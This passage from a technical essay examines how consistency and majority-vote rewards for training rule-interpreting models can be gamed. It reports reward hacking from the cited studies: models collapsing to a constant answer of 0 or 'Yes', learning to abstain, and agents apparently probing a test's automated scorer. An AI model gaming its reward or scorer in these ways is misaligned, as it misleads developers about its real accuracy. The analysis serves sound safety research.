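The other remedy changes the rule instead of the interpreters. For this experiment, He and colleagues replaced the panel of five models with a single model, Qwen2.5-32B, which they prompted with each of the twelve instructions. RuleForge later extended the procedure to whole rulesets.

This experiment also used the five rules with the most disagreement, all different from the five in the first experiment. A smaller Qwen model revised the rules, guided by scenarios with an entropy of at least 0.9, which for twelve interpreters and two verdicts means a split of eight to four or closer. In one version of the method, the model saw three such scenarios and wrote ten candidate revisions, and the software kept the one with the lowest entropy. This cycle repeated until the improvement became negligible. The other version used GRPO to train the model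 to write revisions, rewarding low entropy and few changed characters.

The table shows the selected revisions and their average entropy on the 5,000 held-out conversations.

| Subject of the rule | Original requirement | Revised requirement | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torture, slavery and cruelty | "discourage and oppose" | "not promote or condone" | 0.265 → 0.027 |
| Privacy, property and reputation | "respect" | "not infringe upon" | 0.345 → 0.096 |
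| Freedom of thought and expression | "respect" | contain nothing that "violates" | 0.317 → 0.051 |
| Threats to humanity | "minimize" | "prioritize actions that reduce" | 0.413 → 0.033 |
| Long-term risks for humanity | "minimize" | "prioritize actions that reduce" | 0.337 → 0.016 |

When one of twelve interpreters dissents, the entropy is about 0.41. Disagreement over the original rule on threats to humanity was therefore equivalent to one interpreter dissenting in every conversation. After the revision, it was equivalent to one dissenting in about 8 per cent of conversations.

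These small edits produced large reductions, but those in the first three rows replace a duty with a prohibition. A pasta recipe does nothing to oppose torture, so interpreters could disagree about whether it met the original rule. They can all agree that it meets the new one, because it plainly doesn't promote torture. The new rule is easier to apply because it requires less. For example, a response that described slavery without criticizing it arguably fell short of the original rule but meets the revised one.

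He and colleagues recognise that revisions can shift a rule's meaning, and they cite the torture rule as an example, though their discussion swaps the two versions. Seven people compared the old and new wordings, and the selected revisions are those that most of them did not consider substantial changes. They perceived fewer shifts in the revisions from the GRPO method. But whether a change is substantial depends on the cases the reader has in mind, and someone comparing two sentences in the abstract may not think of the neutral essay on slavery.

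Entropy can fall because a rule now expresses its author's intent more clearly or because it clearly expresses something else, and the measure can't distinguish the two. For the customer-data rule, adding "including contractors" and adding "except contractors" would both bring the entropy on C close to zero. He and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee agreement with the rulemaker's intent, that they chose the twelve strategies ad hoc, and that rulemakers sometimes value ambiguity.

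Disagreement among interpreters is more useful as a sign that the rule's author should review the rule. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* showed this with models' different readings of the Model Spec.

### Rewarding the majority answer

Some developers also train on agreement. In majority-vote training, the model answers a question several times, the software takes the most frequent answer as the label, and each answer that matches it earns a reward of 1. The most frequent of the four sampled answers to C was "no violation", which appeared twice, so training would reward that answer just as if the privacy board had approved the upload.

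Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, warned that a model could exploit a majority-vote reward by answering "0" to every mathematics problem. Rahman and colleagues observed nearly the same behavior when they trained Qwen2.5-3B on science problems with majority-vote rewards. The model's performance improved at first but collapsed after about 500 training steps. At step 846, it correctly calculated in its reasoning that a sugar solution required 68.4 grams of sucrose, and its reasoning on another problem included the right formula for a wheel's maximum speed. It still gave 0 as its final answer to both. Every sampled answer was 0, so each earned the full reward.

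The model retained at least some of its ability to solve these problems, but it had learned to disregard its own solution when it stated the answer. An interpreter trained this way might analyse the subcontractor's contract sensibly and then write "no violation" regardless.

The damage is often milder. In *From the Inside Out*, Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on competition mathematics, once with majority-vote labels and once with the true answers. With majority-vote labels, the model's answers converged much faster, and accuracy levelled off once nearly all the samples for each question agreed. The last column of the table is calculated from their results.

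| Question set | Accuracy before | After voting | After true answers | Share of the gain that voting achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 59% | 80% | 91% | 67% |
| AMC | 33% | 52% | 83% | 39% |
| AIME 2024 | 8% | 22% | 63% | 26% |

The model trained on the test questions, so the results with true answers partly reflect memorised solutions. Still, as one would expect, voting did best where the model was already right most of the time and worst where its majority answer was usually wrong. Yang and colleagues also gave less weight to questions on which the samples had almost stopped varying and used a better way of choosing labels, but together these changes raised accuracy by only one to four percentage points on each set.

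### Why wrong votes can still teach the right thing

Even so, voting improved accuracy on all three sets. This is puzzling because a majority vote only returns the answer the model already gives most often, so it seems unable to teach the model anything new. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) offer an explanation in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. GRPO adds up the changes called for by a whole batch of questions, 256 in their experiments, and applies the total to one shared set of parameters. They calculate that a question's own label accounts for less than 1 per cent of the resulting change in the model's answer to it. A wrong label therefore does little harm to the model's answer to that question, but there is a danger that many wrong labels will push the parameters in the same direction.

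Suppose 100 wrong labels each push the model with a force of 1. If their directions are unrelated, the pushes mostly cancel and total about 10. If they all point the same way, they total 100. The useful pushes from correct labels share a direction, so in a large batch they overwhelm unrelated errors, however frequent. They don't reliably overwhelm errors that share a direction of their own.

Wilson and colleagues tested this by corrupting the true rewards of a small Qwen model in two ways. They either reversed rewards at random or reversed about the same share by a rule that penalised the longest correct responses and rewarded the shortest incorrect ones. They then estimated the cosine between each resulting update and the update from true rewards. A cosine of 1 means the two updates have the same direction, 0 means their directions are unrelated, and a negative number means that training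 moves away from the truth.

| Share of rewards reversed | Reversed at random | Reversed by a shared rule |
|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| About 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| About 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Values slightly above 1 come from sampling error. Majority voting gave the wrong reward to 7.5 per cent of responses and scored 0.997. For all five models, the update from voting pointed in the same direction as the update from true answers, within the margin of error. In mathematics, the errors that win a model's majority vote seem to be mostly specific to each problem.

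Rahman and colleagues' results with deliberately wrong labels fit this account. They replaced the correct answers to some problems with the model's own most frequent wrong answers. In most of their settings, corrupting up to 30 per cent of the problems made little difference, and Qwen models tolerated 70 per cent in mathematics and science. Llama models got worse when 50 per cent or more were corrupted.

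Wilson and colleagues also found that training on some problems could correct the model's answers to others. The model's majority answer was initially wrong on 66 of 134 hard problems that it never trained on. After 20 steps of majority-vote training, its majority answer was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as chance variation between samples would produce.

Although the updates were similar, the outcomes differed. On all 500 problems in the same test, the share with a correct majority rose from 74.7 to 77.2 per cent with voting and to 84.5 per cent with true answers. Small errors accumulated over successive steps slightly faster than unrelated errors would. The training runs were short and used one model, from a family known to improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness.

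Wilson and colleagues expect voting to fail when many questions share a misconception, or when training returns to the same questions until their errors accumulate. They recommend using fresh, varied questions and taking votes from the current model instead of an earlier copy. In experiments by Rahman and colleagues, only models with specialised mathematical training improved with voting without extra preparation. A small Llama model that had failed began to improve after training on worked reasoning, and improved more if it had also been trained on a large body of mathematical text.

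### When a wrong majority becomes permanent

Training repeatedly on the same questions can also lock a model into one answer. In *The Race Is Decided Early!*, Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026) trained three small models with majority-vote rewards on multiple-choice questions with ten options. They considered a question locked once one option reached a probability of 95 per cent. In the runs they continued to 300 steps, 1,792 questions locked, and no other option ever overtook the locked one.

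The outcome usually depends on a short contest between the two leading options. While they are close, chance determines which one gets more votes in the next few groups of samples. The reward then increases that option's lead, making it more likely to win the next vote. In one simulated example where the two leading options started close, the one that started behind won 30 per cent of the time.

The questions also affect one another. When 64 questions shared the same parameters, the option that led at the start won in 68 per cent of cases, compared with 83 per cent when the model was trained on each question alone. Hwang and colleagues could predict many outcomes before training from the model's initial probabilities and from how strongly a change in one option's score would affect the others. A developer could use such predictions to find the questions whose outcome is still open and focus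 labelling on them. So far the method covers only single-letter answers without written reasoning.

For C, two training runs from the same starting model could therefore produce opposite readings of "third party", each held with near certainty. Before training, the interpreter's divided samples gave some indication that the question was open, but its answers after training would give none.

### What an unsettled rule can offer

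Some of the conditions for successful voting are easy to meet. A developer can take votes from the current model and track its accuracy on clear cases, such as A and B, to stop training before the model collapses.

Varied questions are harder to supply. A company with one rule can write hundreds of scenarios, but every prompt contains that rule and depends on the same few words, and training will reuse the same scenarios many times. Mixing in other companies' rules would help, because a misreading of "third party" would then affect only part of each batch.

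Of the conditions, rule interpretation seems least likely to meet the one about errors. A slip in one algebra problem seldom recurs in a geometry problem, but an interpreter that takes "third party" to mean any separate company will make the same mistake about parcel carriers, payment processors and printers. A larger batch won't cancel these errors because they share a cause, much like the rewards that Wilson and colleagues reversed by response length. Mixing in other rules doesn't remove a general habit of reading either, and the broad lean of He and colleagues' five models suggests that such habits exist. This inference comes from experiments in mathematics, and a developer could test it by measuring the updates on labelled cases about rules.

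C has no true reward, so the comparison with true rewards is meaningless there. Voting is most trustworthy when every sample agrees, as on A, but then the model doesn't change. It changes in response to cases that split the vote, which for an interpreter include the unsettled ones.

One way to make voting safer is to have something outside the model check the winning answer, as *JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) does for mathematics. The model's votes select one candidate answer, and a program called Lean tries to verify a formal proof of it. If the proof succeeds, the answers that match the candidate earn the reward. If it doesn't, the reward penalises the majority answer and favours the more popular of the remaining answers. This keeps the model from converging on a popular but unverified answer. The paper argues that a less demanding safeguard, requiring the vote to hold across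 reworded prompts, usually delays gaming without preventing it.

No proof checker can confirm a reading of "third party", so under this scheme C would always count as unconfirmed. Training would then penalise a reading simply for having the most votes. The privacy board could replace the proof checker, but voting would then save little effort. An interpreter has only three verdicts to choose from, and a board that can say whether "no violation" is right for C has already decided the case. In mathematics, by contrast, voting narrows countless possible answers to one worth checking.

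## Ways to score as consistent without reading the rule

A pure consistency reward depends only on how an interpreter's verdicts relate to one another, so any mutually consistent set of verdicts earns the full reward, even if it misapplies the rule. To check the verdicts against the rule, a developer needs outside information, such as a ruling from the privacy board.

Let v be 1 for "violation" and 0 for "no violation", and let the reward for two wordings x and x′ of one case be 1 − |v(x) − v(x′)|. Take an interpreter that is right about every case, and replace each verdict v with 1 − v. The new interpreter lets the company sell its customer list to the broker (A) and stops every parcel (B). It earns the same reward as before, because

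|(1 − v(x)) − (1 − v(x′))| = |v(x) − v(x′)|

A check that compares similar cases is harder to pass by reversing the rule. An interpreter that reverses the rule permits the sale when no customer has agreed and blocks it when every customer has, so it treats the worse case more leniently. But a person has to judge which case is worse, and an interpreter that gives every case the same verdict still passes.

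### Searching for knowledge by consistency

Researchers have argued over the same point while trying to find out what language models know. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to answer yes/no questions from a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, without using any labels. Their method turns each question into two statements, one that answers "yes" and one that answers "no". A small classifier called a probe takes the activations for each statement and outputs the probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ that the statements are true. Training minimises

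(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term pushes the two probabilities to add up to 1. On its own, it has the degenerate solution of outputting 0.5 for everything, much as an interpreter might always answer "unsure". The second term removes that solution by pushing one of the probabilities towards zero.

Averaged over five models and ten datasets, the probes were right 71.2 per cent of the time, compared with 67.2 per cent for the models' own answers and 83.7 per cent for probes trained on labels. Burns and colleagues argued that truth has a consistent structure that few other features in a model are likely to share. Their formula sorts statements into two groups but doesn't determine which group is true, so they reported whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy. They also suggested identifying the false group by taking a statement from each group and seeing where the claim that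 both are true falls, since that claim must be false. The check that Liao and colleagues used across rules similarly rules out a complete reversal of verdicts, because a set containing one broken rule and one unbroken rule must count as broken. But it accepts any verdicts on the single rules as long as the verdict on the set follows from them.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the formula of Burns and colleagues is compatible with any labelling. We can sort the questions into two groups in any way, for example by whether they have an even number of letters. If p⁺ is 1 and p⁻ is 0 for one group, and the reverse for the other, both terms of the formula are zero for every question.

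The proof does not show which labelling a probe will find in practice, so Farquhar and colleagues tested this by adding the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of film reviews. The probes did no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones, and many of them sorted the reviews perfectly by the added word. When the prompt instead gave the opinion of Alice, an expert whom everyone copies, the probes predicted her opinion rather than the review's, though they may only have detected whether the word in her opinion matched the word in the proposed answer. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) attributes such failures to an implicit assumption in the probing method, which first removes the most prominent difference between the paired statements, their wording, and then assumes that the next most prominent is knowledge.

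Later methods still use consistency, and some work well. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) searched for a set of labels in which a pretrained model can predict each label from all the others. Giving every example the same label also scores well on that measure, so they added a penalty for contradictions, such as marking two different answers to one question as true. Training on the resulting labels matched training on the true labels in tests of truthfulness and mathematical correctness. The penalty discourages marking every answer true but not marking every answer false, which creates no contradictions, so something else must have kept the search away from that solution.

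Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) offer a plausible explanation in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*. They show that several methods of this kind favour the labels that are easiest to compress given what the model learned in pretraining. Their theory predicts that such methods succeed to the extent that the pretrained model approximates the process that generates the true labels, though the experimental support is still preliminary. If the theory is right, optimizing for consistency works only by drawing on the pretrained model's implicit knowledge of the true labels.

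The method should then fail where pretraining offers no guidance. Wen and colleagues tested this with pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, and their method did no better than guessing. In the subcontractor upload case (C), the method would probably give "third party" its most common meaning in the pretraining text. If the company means something else, the interpreter could discover that only by chance.

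### Strategies that agree with themselves

The table shows how several simple strategies handle the broker sale and the parcel carrier, before and after the edits that should reverse the verdicts (signed forms for the sale, advertising by the carrier). A strategy scores a point for each case it judges correctly both before and after the edit.

| Strategy | Sale (A) | Sale with signed forms | Delivery (B) | Delivery with advertising | Pairs right |
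|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct reading | Violation | No violation | No violation | Violation | 2 |
| Always "no violation" | No violation | No violation | No violation | No violation | 0 |
| Always "violation" | Violation | Violation | Violation | Violation | 0 |
| Always "unsure" | Unsure | Unsure | Unsure | Unsure | 0 |
| "Violation" if the request says "broker" | Violation | Violation | No violation | No violation | 0 |
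| Ignores the facts | Violation | Violation | Violation | Violation | 0 |
| Narrowest literal reading | Violation | No violation | Violation | Violation | 1 |
| Every verdict reversed | No violation | Violation | Violation | No violation | 0 |

All of them earn the full reward for paraphrase invariance, provided that the paraphrases keep the word "broker". Most also satisfy some further reward.

An interpreter that always answers "no violation" passes every comparison of like cases and has high accuracy wherever violations are rare, but it gets the broker sale wrong. One that always answers "violation" passes the consistency check across rules, and a developer who counts only missed violations will find none. Its error shows up in the parcel carrier case.

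Always answering "unsure" also passes the check across rules, because a set of "unsure" verdicts implies "unsure" for the whole. An interpreter that blocks one obvious broker sale and answers "unsure" in 99 other cases is perfectly consistent, and it also has perfect accuracy if the developer excludes abstentions. The developer can detect this by measuring how many settled cases get a definite verdict.

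An interpreter that looks for the word "broker" is doing what the probes did with "Banana" and "Shed". It can also match experts' labels where the word is an annotation artefact. It gives both verdicts, so a count of them would look normal. Calling the broker a "data partner" exposes the problem, and so does putting "broker" into a harmless request, such as sending a customer's file to the insurance broker she has asked the company to contact.

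An interpreter that ignores the facts may still respond to the rule's text. It might answer "violation" when a rule begins "do not" and "no violation" when it begins "the agent may". For the customer-data rule, this gives the same verdicts as always answering "violation". But its verdicts vary across rules and change when a tester replaces "do not" with "may", so it can pass sensitivity tests that edit only the rule. To detect this, the tester has to change the facts while keeping the rule fixed, or delete the facts and check whether the interpreter still gives a confident verdict.

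The narrowest literal reading is the hardest to detect because it is a coherent interpretation of the rule. In this reading, "third party" means any separate company and "consent" means a signed form. A model that applies it judges the broker sale correctly, responds correctly to the signed forms and treats like cases alike. Its verdicts don't conflict, so detecting this reading requires a correct label for the parcel carrier case.

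Another strategy, not listed in the table, develops during training. Suppose an interpreter correctly blocks the broker sale when it sees only the customer-data rule, but permits the sale when that rule is one of 57. If training rewards agreement between the two verdicts, the interpreter gets the same reward for correcting its verdict on the hard 57-rule prompt as for changing its verdict on the easy one-rule prompt to match. A developer can detect the second outcome by comparing the interpreter's verdicts on easy prompts before and after training, as Liao and colleagues did.

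### How a constant answer can outscore a good reader

Suppose that 20 of 100 cases are violations, and that an interpreter judges 90 per cent of violations and 90 per cent of non-violations correctly. If its errors on two wordings of the same case are independent, it gives both wordings the same answer 82 per cent of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). The table compares it with an interpreter that always answers "no violation". Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on violations and the accuracy on non-violations.

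| Score | Right 90% of the time | Always "no violation" |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement across two wordings | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Accuracy | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Agreement + accuracy | 1.72 | 1.80 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Agreement + balanced accuracy | 1.72 | 1.50 |

A reward for agreement alone favours the constant answer, and adding plain accuracy doesn't change that. With balanced accuracy, the better reader wins.

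Balanced accuracy isn't always enough, though. An interpreter with accuracy a agrees with itself a² + (1 − a)² of the time. To outscore a constant answer, it needs an accuracy of about 93 per cent if the reward uses plain accuracy, or about 81 per cent if it uses balanced accuracy. An interpreter that is right 75 per cent of the time, as one might be early in training, scores 1.375 with balanced accuracy, while a constant answer scores 1.5. Balanced accuracy would have to count more than 1.5 times as much as agreement for that interpreter to score higher by reading the rule.

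These figures assume independent errors. If the 90 per cent reader made the same mistakes in both wordings, it would agree with itself every time and score 1.90 under either sum. It would be no more accurate than before, so the agreement term partly rewards making the same mistake twice.

### A medical model that answered "Yes" to everything

Researchers have seen this collapse, though in a model that answers questions about chest X-rays rather than legal questions. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, worked with MedGemma-4B, a small model that takes images and text. In one example, it answered yes to "Is there pleural effusion?" but leaned towards no on "Is pleural fluid present?", which means the same thing. The researchers first trained it only to give the same probabilities of "Yes" and "No"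 for both wordings of a question. Within one pass through the training data, it learned to answer "Yes" to every question, whatever the image showed. The differences between wordings almost disappeared, and accuracy fell to chance.

Sadanandan and Behzadan then added a second term of equal weight, which penalised wrong answers. On 158 test questions, the number of flipped answers fell from 23 to 7 and accuracy fell from 84.2 to 82.3 per cent. On a second dataset of 250 questions, half with the answer yes and half no, the flip rate fell from 13.6 to 7.8 per cent and accuracy rose from 66.4 to 69.4 per cent. With so few questions, both changes in accuracy could be due to chance. The accuracy term prevented the collapse, but greater consistency did not clearly improve accuracy. In preliminary runs, giving the accuracy term less weight risked a partial collapse, as would be expected from the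 arithmetic above.

The experiment used one model and questions with only two possible answers. An interpreter trained only for agreement would have the same incentive. In a similar collapse, a model trained with majority voting learned to answer 0 to its science problems. But the remedy in the medical experiment required a true answer for every training question, which a developer doesn't have for C.

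### Defences against collapse

A few labelled cases, used as anchors, rule out the crudest strategies. A label on the broker sale rules out the reversed interpreter and the one that always answers "no violation", and a label on the parcel carrier rules out the one that always answers "violation" and the narrowest literal reading. These cases give GRPO no training signal while the interpreter gets them right, but GRPO penalises wrong answers once it starts to drift. The proof by Farquhar and colleagues still applies to every unlabelled case, since an interpreter can match every anchor and answer arbitrarily elsewhere. The labels should cover many kinds of recipient and consent, because labelling a hundred broker sales would be little better than labelling one.

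Where labels are missing, a developer can set the targets before training and keep them unchanged. Ni, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning via Self-Consistency for Diffusion-based Video Reasoning*, trained a model that solves visual puzzles by generating video. They warn that rewarding agreement among a model's current answers can make it converge on answers that are consistent but wrong, such as never marking anything in the image. So they had the model solve each puzzle ten times before training, then rewarded it for matching that frozen consensus. On mazes, the trained model produced valid routes 95.6 per cent of the time, close to the 98.9 per cent achieved when the reward used true answers. Their main comparisons don't include a consensus updated during training, so the effect of freezing it is unclear from those results.

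Fixed targets taken from an earlier model preserve the mistakes that model repeated. When Ni and colleagues asked a model to mark a particular object in a picture, points marked in all ten attempts belonged to that object only 64.6 per cent of the time. Fixed targets can also be lopsided. If a frozen interpreter answers "no violation" in 80 of 100 cases, a model that always answers "no violation" will match it 80 per cent of the time. Liao and colleagues used a frozen copy and penalised drift from it, but one of their two trained models still ended up answering "violation" almost every time.

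A target can also change slowly. *ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains judge models without human labels to choose the better of two responses. In each round, it takes the average of the model's current votes on each example, scored +1 or −1, and adds the average of the labels stored for that example in earlier rounds. The sign of the sum becomes the new label, and if the sum is zero, the example produces no reward.

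In the parcel carrier example, this would slow any change of reading. Suppose the four stored labels are all "violation" (+1) and every current sample is "no violation" (−1). The sum is zero, so the correct samples receive no reward that round. The software stores the zero, the stored average falls to 0.8, and another unanimous vote then changes the label. This protects correct and incorrect readings equally from sudden drift. The measured benefit was small. With an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, Liang and colleagues report an average of 72.2 per cent on five benchmarks, compared with 71.7 for ordinary majority voting and 72.5 for training on labelled data. Adding a reward for explanations that were similar to one another raised the average to 73.5.

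Balanced cases expose a model that gives the same answer every time. Before any training, the video model of Ni and colleagues almost always reported finding the target object. It was right in 96.2 per cent of the pictures that contained the object and in 0.6 per cent of those that didn't. Half of the test pictures contained it, so accuracy was 48.4 per cent. If 90 per cent had contained it, the same behaviour would have scored about 87 per cent. For an interpreter, the cases have to be balanced within any feature it might rely on, so about half of the requests that mention a broker should be permissible.

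Sensitivity pairs achieve this balance one case at a time. Ni and colleagues recoloured the object in some training pictures so that it no longer fitted the description, then had the frozen model label the altered pictures. Accuracy after the first stage of training was 78.2 per cent with these pictures and 69.4 per cent without them. The developer must also check the direction of each change. The reversed interpreter in the earlier table changes its verdict on both edits, so it would get full marks on a test that checked only whether the verdict had changed. JudgeBench, one of the benchmarks Liang and colleagues used, avoids the problem by presenting two responses in both orders and counting a judge as correct only if it picks the better one both times, so a judge that always picks the first response scores zero.

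None of this stops an interpreter from avoiding verdicts by answering "unsure" if abstaining carries no penalty. Suppose a right verdict scores 1, a wrong one scores −3 and "unsure" scores 0. Giving a verdict is then better than abstaining only if the verdict is more than 75 per cent likely to be right. An interpreter that is right 70 per cent of the time would average −0.2 per verdict, so training would teach it to abstain, much as the legal model trained on surface features stopped giving answers. Scoring "unsure" at −0.4 lowers the threshold to 65 per cent, so the same interpreter would do better by answering.

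The penalty for answering "unsure" should apply only to settled cases. The second term in Burns and colleagues' formula penalises a probability of 0.5 on every question, which is reasonable when every question has an answer. Under the customer-data rule, "unsure" is the right verdict on the aggregate statistics (D) and, for now, on C, so it should earn the full reward there. So someone has to decide which cases are settled before the developer sets the penalty.

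## Whether every fidelity measure becomes something to game

Every signal discussed so far also rewards some interpreters that misread the rule. One could conclude that any measure of fidelity will fail once a developer trains on it. This would be an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that optimising a proxy tends to produce perverse results. The argument has four premises:

1. Every available signal departs from fidelity on some cases.
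2. Training pushes the signal up.
3. The model can find the cases where the signal and fidelity part.
4. Nothing else in training penalises going there.

If all four are true, the signal rises while fidelity stalls or falls. If a developer can make any one of them false, that conclusion no longer follows.

### When a signal is safe to raise

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give the first premise a precise form. Let J(π) be the average reward that a policy π earns, where a policy is a way of choosing answers. Two rewards are hackable if some pair of policies satisfies

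J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

If a signal and fidelity are unhackable, raising the signal can never lower fidelity.

Suppose fidelity is the number of right verdicts on three settled cases: the broker sale (A), the parcel carrier (B), and a version of the statistics (D) that exposes the village's only customer. The developer has labels for A and B, and the training signal is the number of right verdicts on those two. If the interpreter always gives the same verdict on a given case, this signal is unhackable, meaning that fidelity never falls when the signal rises. Any rise in the signal adds at least one point to fidelity, and the interpreter can lose at most one point on D. With a label for A alone, the signal is hackable, because an interpreter could correct its verdict on A and start getting both B and D wrong.

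But GRPO changes probabilities. With labels only for A and B, training might raise the chance of a right verdict on A from 0.9 to 1 and lower it on D from 0.9 to 0.5. The signal rises by 0.1 while expected fidelity falls by 0.3. Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If the policies include every such mixture of answers, a signal that isn't constant is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as fidelity does. This holds even among policies that already score close to the maximum.

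A signal can be inaccurate and still rank policies correctly. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that always adds the same constant to the true reward. GRPO subtracts the group's average, so the constant would have no effect. The first premise must therefore mean that the signal sometimes scores a worse interpreter above a better one. That is almost certainly true of any signal for the customer-data rule, but it makes gaming possible without making it inevitable. Skalse and colleagues stress that their definition is strict, since it counts a pair of policies even if training would never lead from one to the other.

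### How far training pushes

The second premise is true by design, because GRPO makes higher-scoring answers more probable. The important question is how far GRPO moves the model, which researchers usually measure by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The divergence is zero before GRPO training and grows as the model's output probabilities move away from the original ones. Its unit is the nat when it is calculated with natural logarithms.

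Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, plotted true reward against this distance. They used one reward model in place of human judgement and optimised against proxies for it. The proxy score kept rising, while the true reward rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the curve has the form

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β depend on the proxy's size and training data. Under this formula, the true reward peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the entire gain has disappeared by the time the divergence is about 7.4 times (e²) what it was at the peak. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula also fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model.

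Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much data a longer run needs. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter model, then used each proxy to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers to a prompt. With M comparisons and a divergence of K, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

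As the number of comparisons, M, grows from 600 to 300,000, √log M increases by only about 40 per cent. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting the divergence grow in line with log M, because pushing further risks over-optimising the proxy. If something similar holds for interpreters, a developer with a few hundred labels can safely train for only a short run, and doubling the labels would barely lengthen it. Aouad and colleagues tested free-form answers to general prompts, though, so the exact law may not carry over to a choice among three verdicts.

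True reward can also improve throughout, decline immediately, or decline and then recover, according to work by Khalaf and colleagues cited in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*. The accuracy of the legal model that learned to stop answering declined early. *Better Call Reward* reports that it was 50 per cent on 84 held-out questions after 15 of 476 training steps, 44 per cent after 30 and 33 per cent after 45. The KL divergence from the starting model at step 45 was only about 0.007. With so few questions the accuracy figures are imprecise, but they show that a model can get worse while staying very close to its starting point.

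### Whether the model finds the weak cases

The third premise is most plausible for agents that can explore their surroundings. During a security test, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked.

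An interpreter that only answers prompts has fewer opportunities to game its training signal. It finds a weakness by happening to write an answer that exploits it, and GRPO then reinforces that answer. Some weaknesses stay hidden because such answers are too rare. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a signal is wrong only about outputs that the untrained model almost never produces, training on it for a limited time leads to nearly the same model as training on the true reward. For longer runs, the initial probability of those outputs has to be exponentially smaller. The proof also assumes a simplified model with a single prompt.

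Errors in a training signal can help. Shang and colleagues show that if a model already produces a mediocre answer more often than the best one, training can draw it toward the mediocre answer and stall its progress. For example, a rubric for the subcontractor upload (C) might give half marks for writing that "the recipient's status requires consideration". If the interpreter writes this far more often than a full analysis, it could learn to stop there. Giving the sentence no marks would understate its value but might produce a better interpreter.

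These results are somewhat reassuring about bizarre exploits, but less so about wrong verdicts. An interpreter usually gives at least two of its three possible verdicts across repeated answers to a hard case. The interpreter that leaned towards blocking the parcels in B did so in about 11 of 20 answers, so it did not need to discover that verdict during training. The third premise is therefore often true, even of weak interpreters.

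### What holds the model back

The fourth premise is false wherever another part of the training penalises the gaming. Labels penalise it directly, but only in the cases they cover. Most developers also penalise the model for diverging from the original model.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) explains when such a penalty works. It defines a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward on the behaviour of an original policy. In one of the paper's simulations, a few self-driving cars share a road with human drivers, and the true aim is to shorten everyone's commute. Average speed is a reasonable proxy because faster traffic usually means shorter commutes. But cars trained on average speed alone blocked the on-ramps, which sped up highway traffic and left the cars on the ramps stuck. The correlation had held for ordinary driving, but training led the cars to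 drive differently.

Let r be the correlation under the original policy, and measure gains in standard deviations of each reward under that policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

where χ² is another measure of how far the trained policy has moved. It penalises behaviour that was rare under the original policy much more heavily than KL divergence does. With r = 0.8, a proxy gain of 0.4 and a χ² of 0.25, the true gain is at least (0.4 − 0.3) / 0.8 ≈ 0.13. If further training raises the proxy gain to 0.5 and χ² to 1, the bound becomes (0.5 − 0.6) / 0.8 ≈ −0.13. The proxy has improved, but the guarantee of any real improvement is gone.

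Their experiments included a language model trained with a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward.

| Training | True reward |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 16.37 |
| Proxy with no penalty | 9.16 |
| Proxy with a KL penalty | 16.81 |
| Proxy with a χ² penalty | 16.94 |

Either penalty turned a large loss into a small gain. But these results use the penalty strength that gave the best true reward, and a developer who can't measure fidelity can't choose the strength that way. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty didn't measurably improve true reward at a given distance from the starting model. The two findings are compatible if the penalty helps mainly by keeping the model close to that starting point, much as stopping training early would.

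Keeping an interpreter close to its starting model offers limited protection. If the wrong verdict on B starts with a probability of 55 per cent, making it certain takes a divergence of at least ln(1/0.55) ≈ 0.60 nats on that case. Making the right verdict certain takes at least ln(1/0.45) ≈ 0.80 nats, so a KL penalty strong enough to prevent the wrong change would also prevent the right one. The theorem of Laidlaw and colleagues doesn't help here either, because a reward for agreeing with the majority is negatively correlated with fidelity on any case where the majority is wrong. A penalty can also fail to have its intended effect, as the single-rule drift penalty did with Liao and colleagues' smaller model.

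### Unlimited training and a short run

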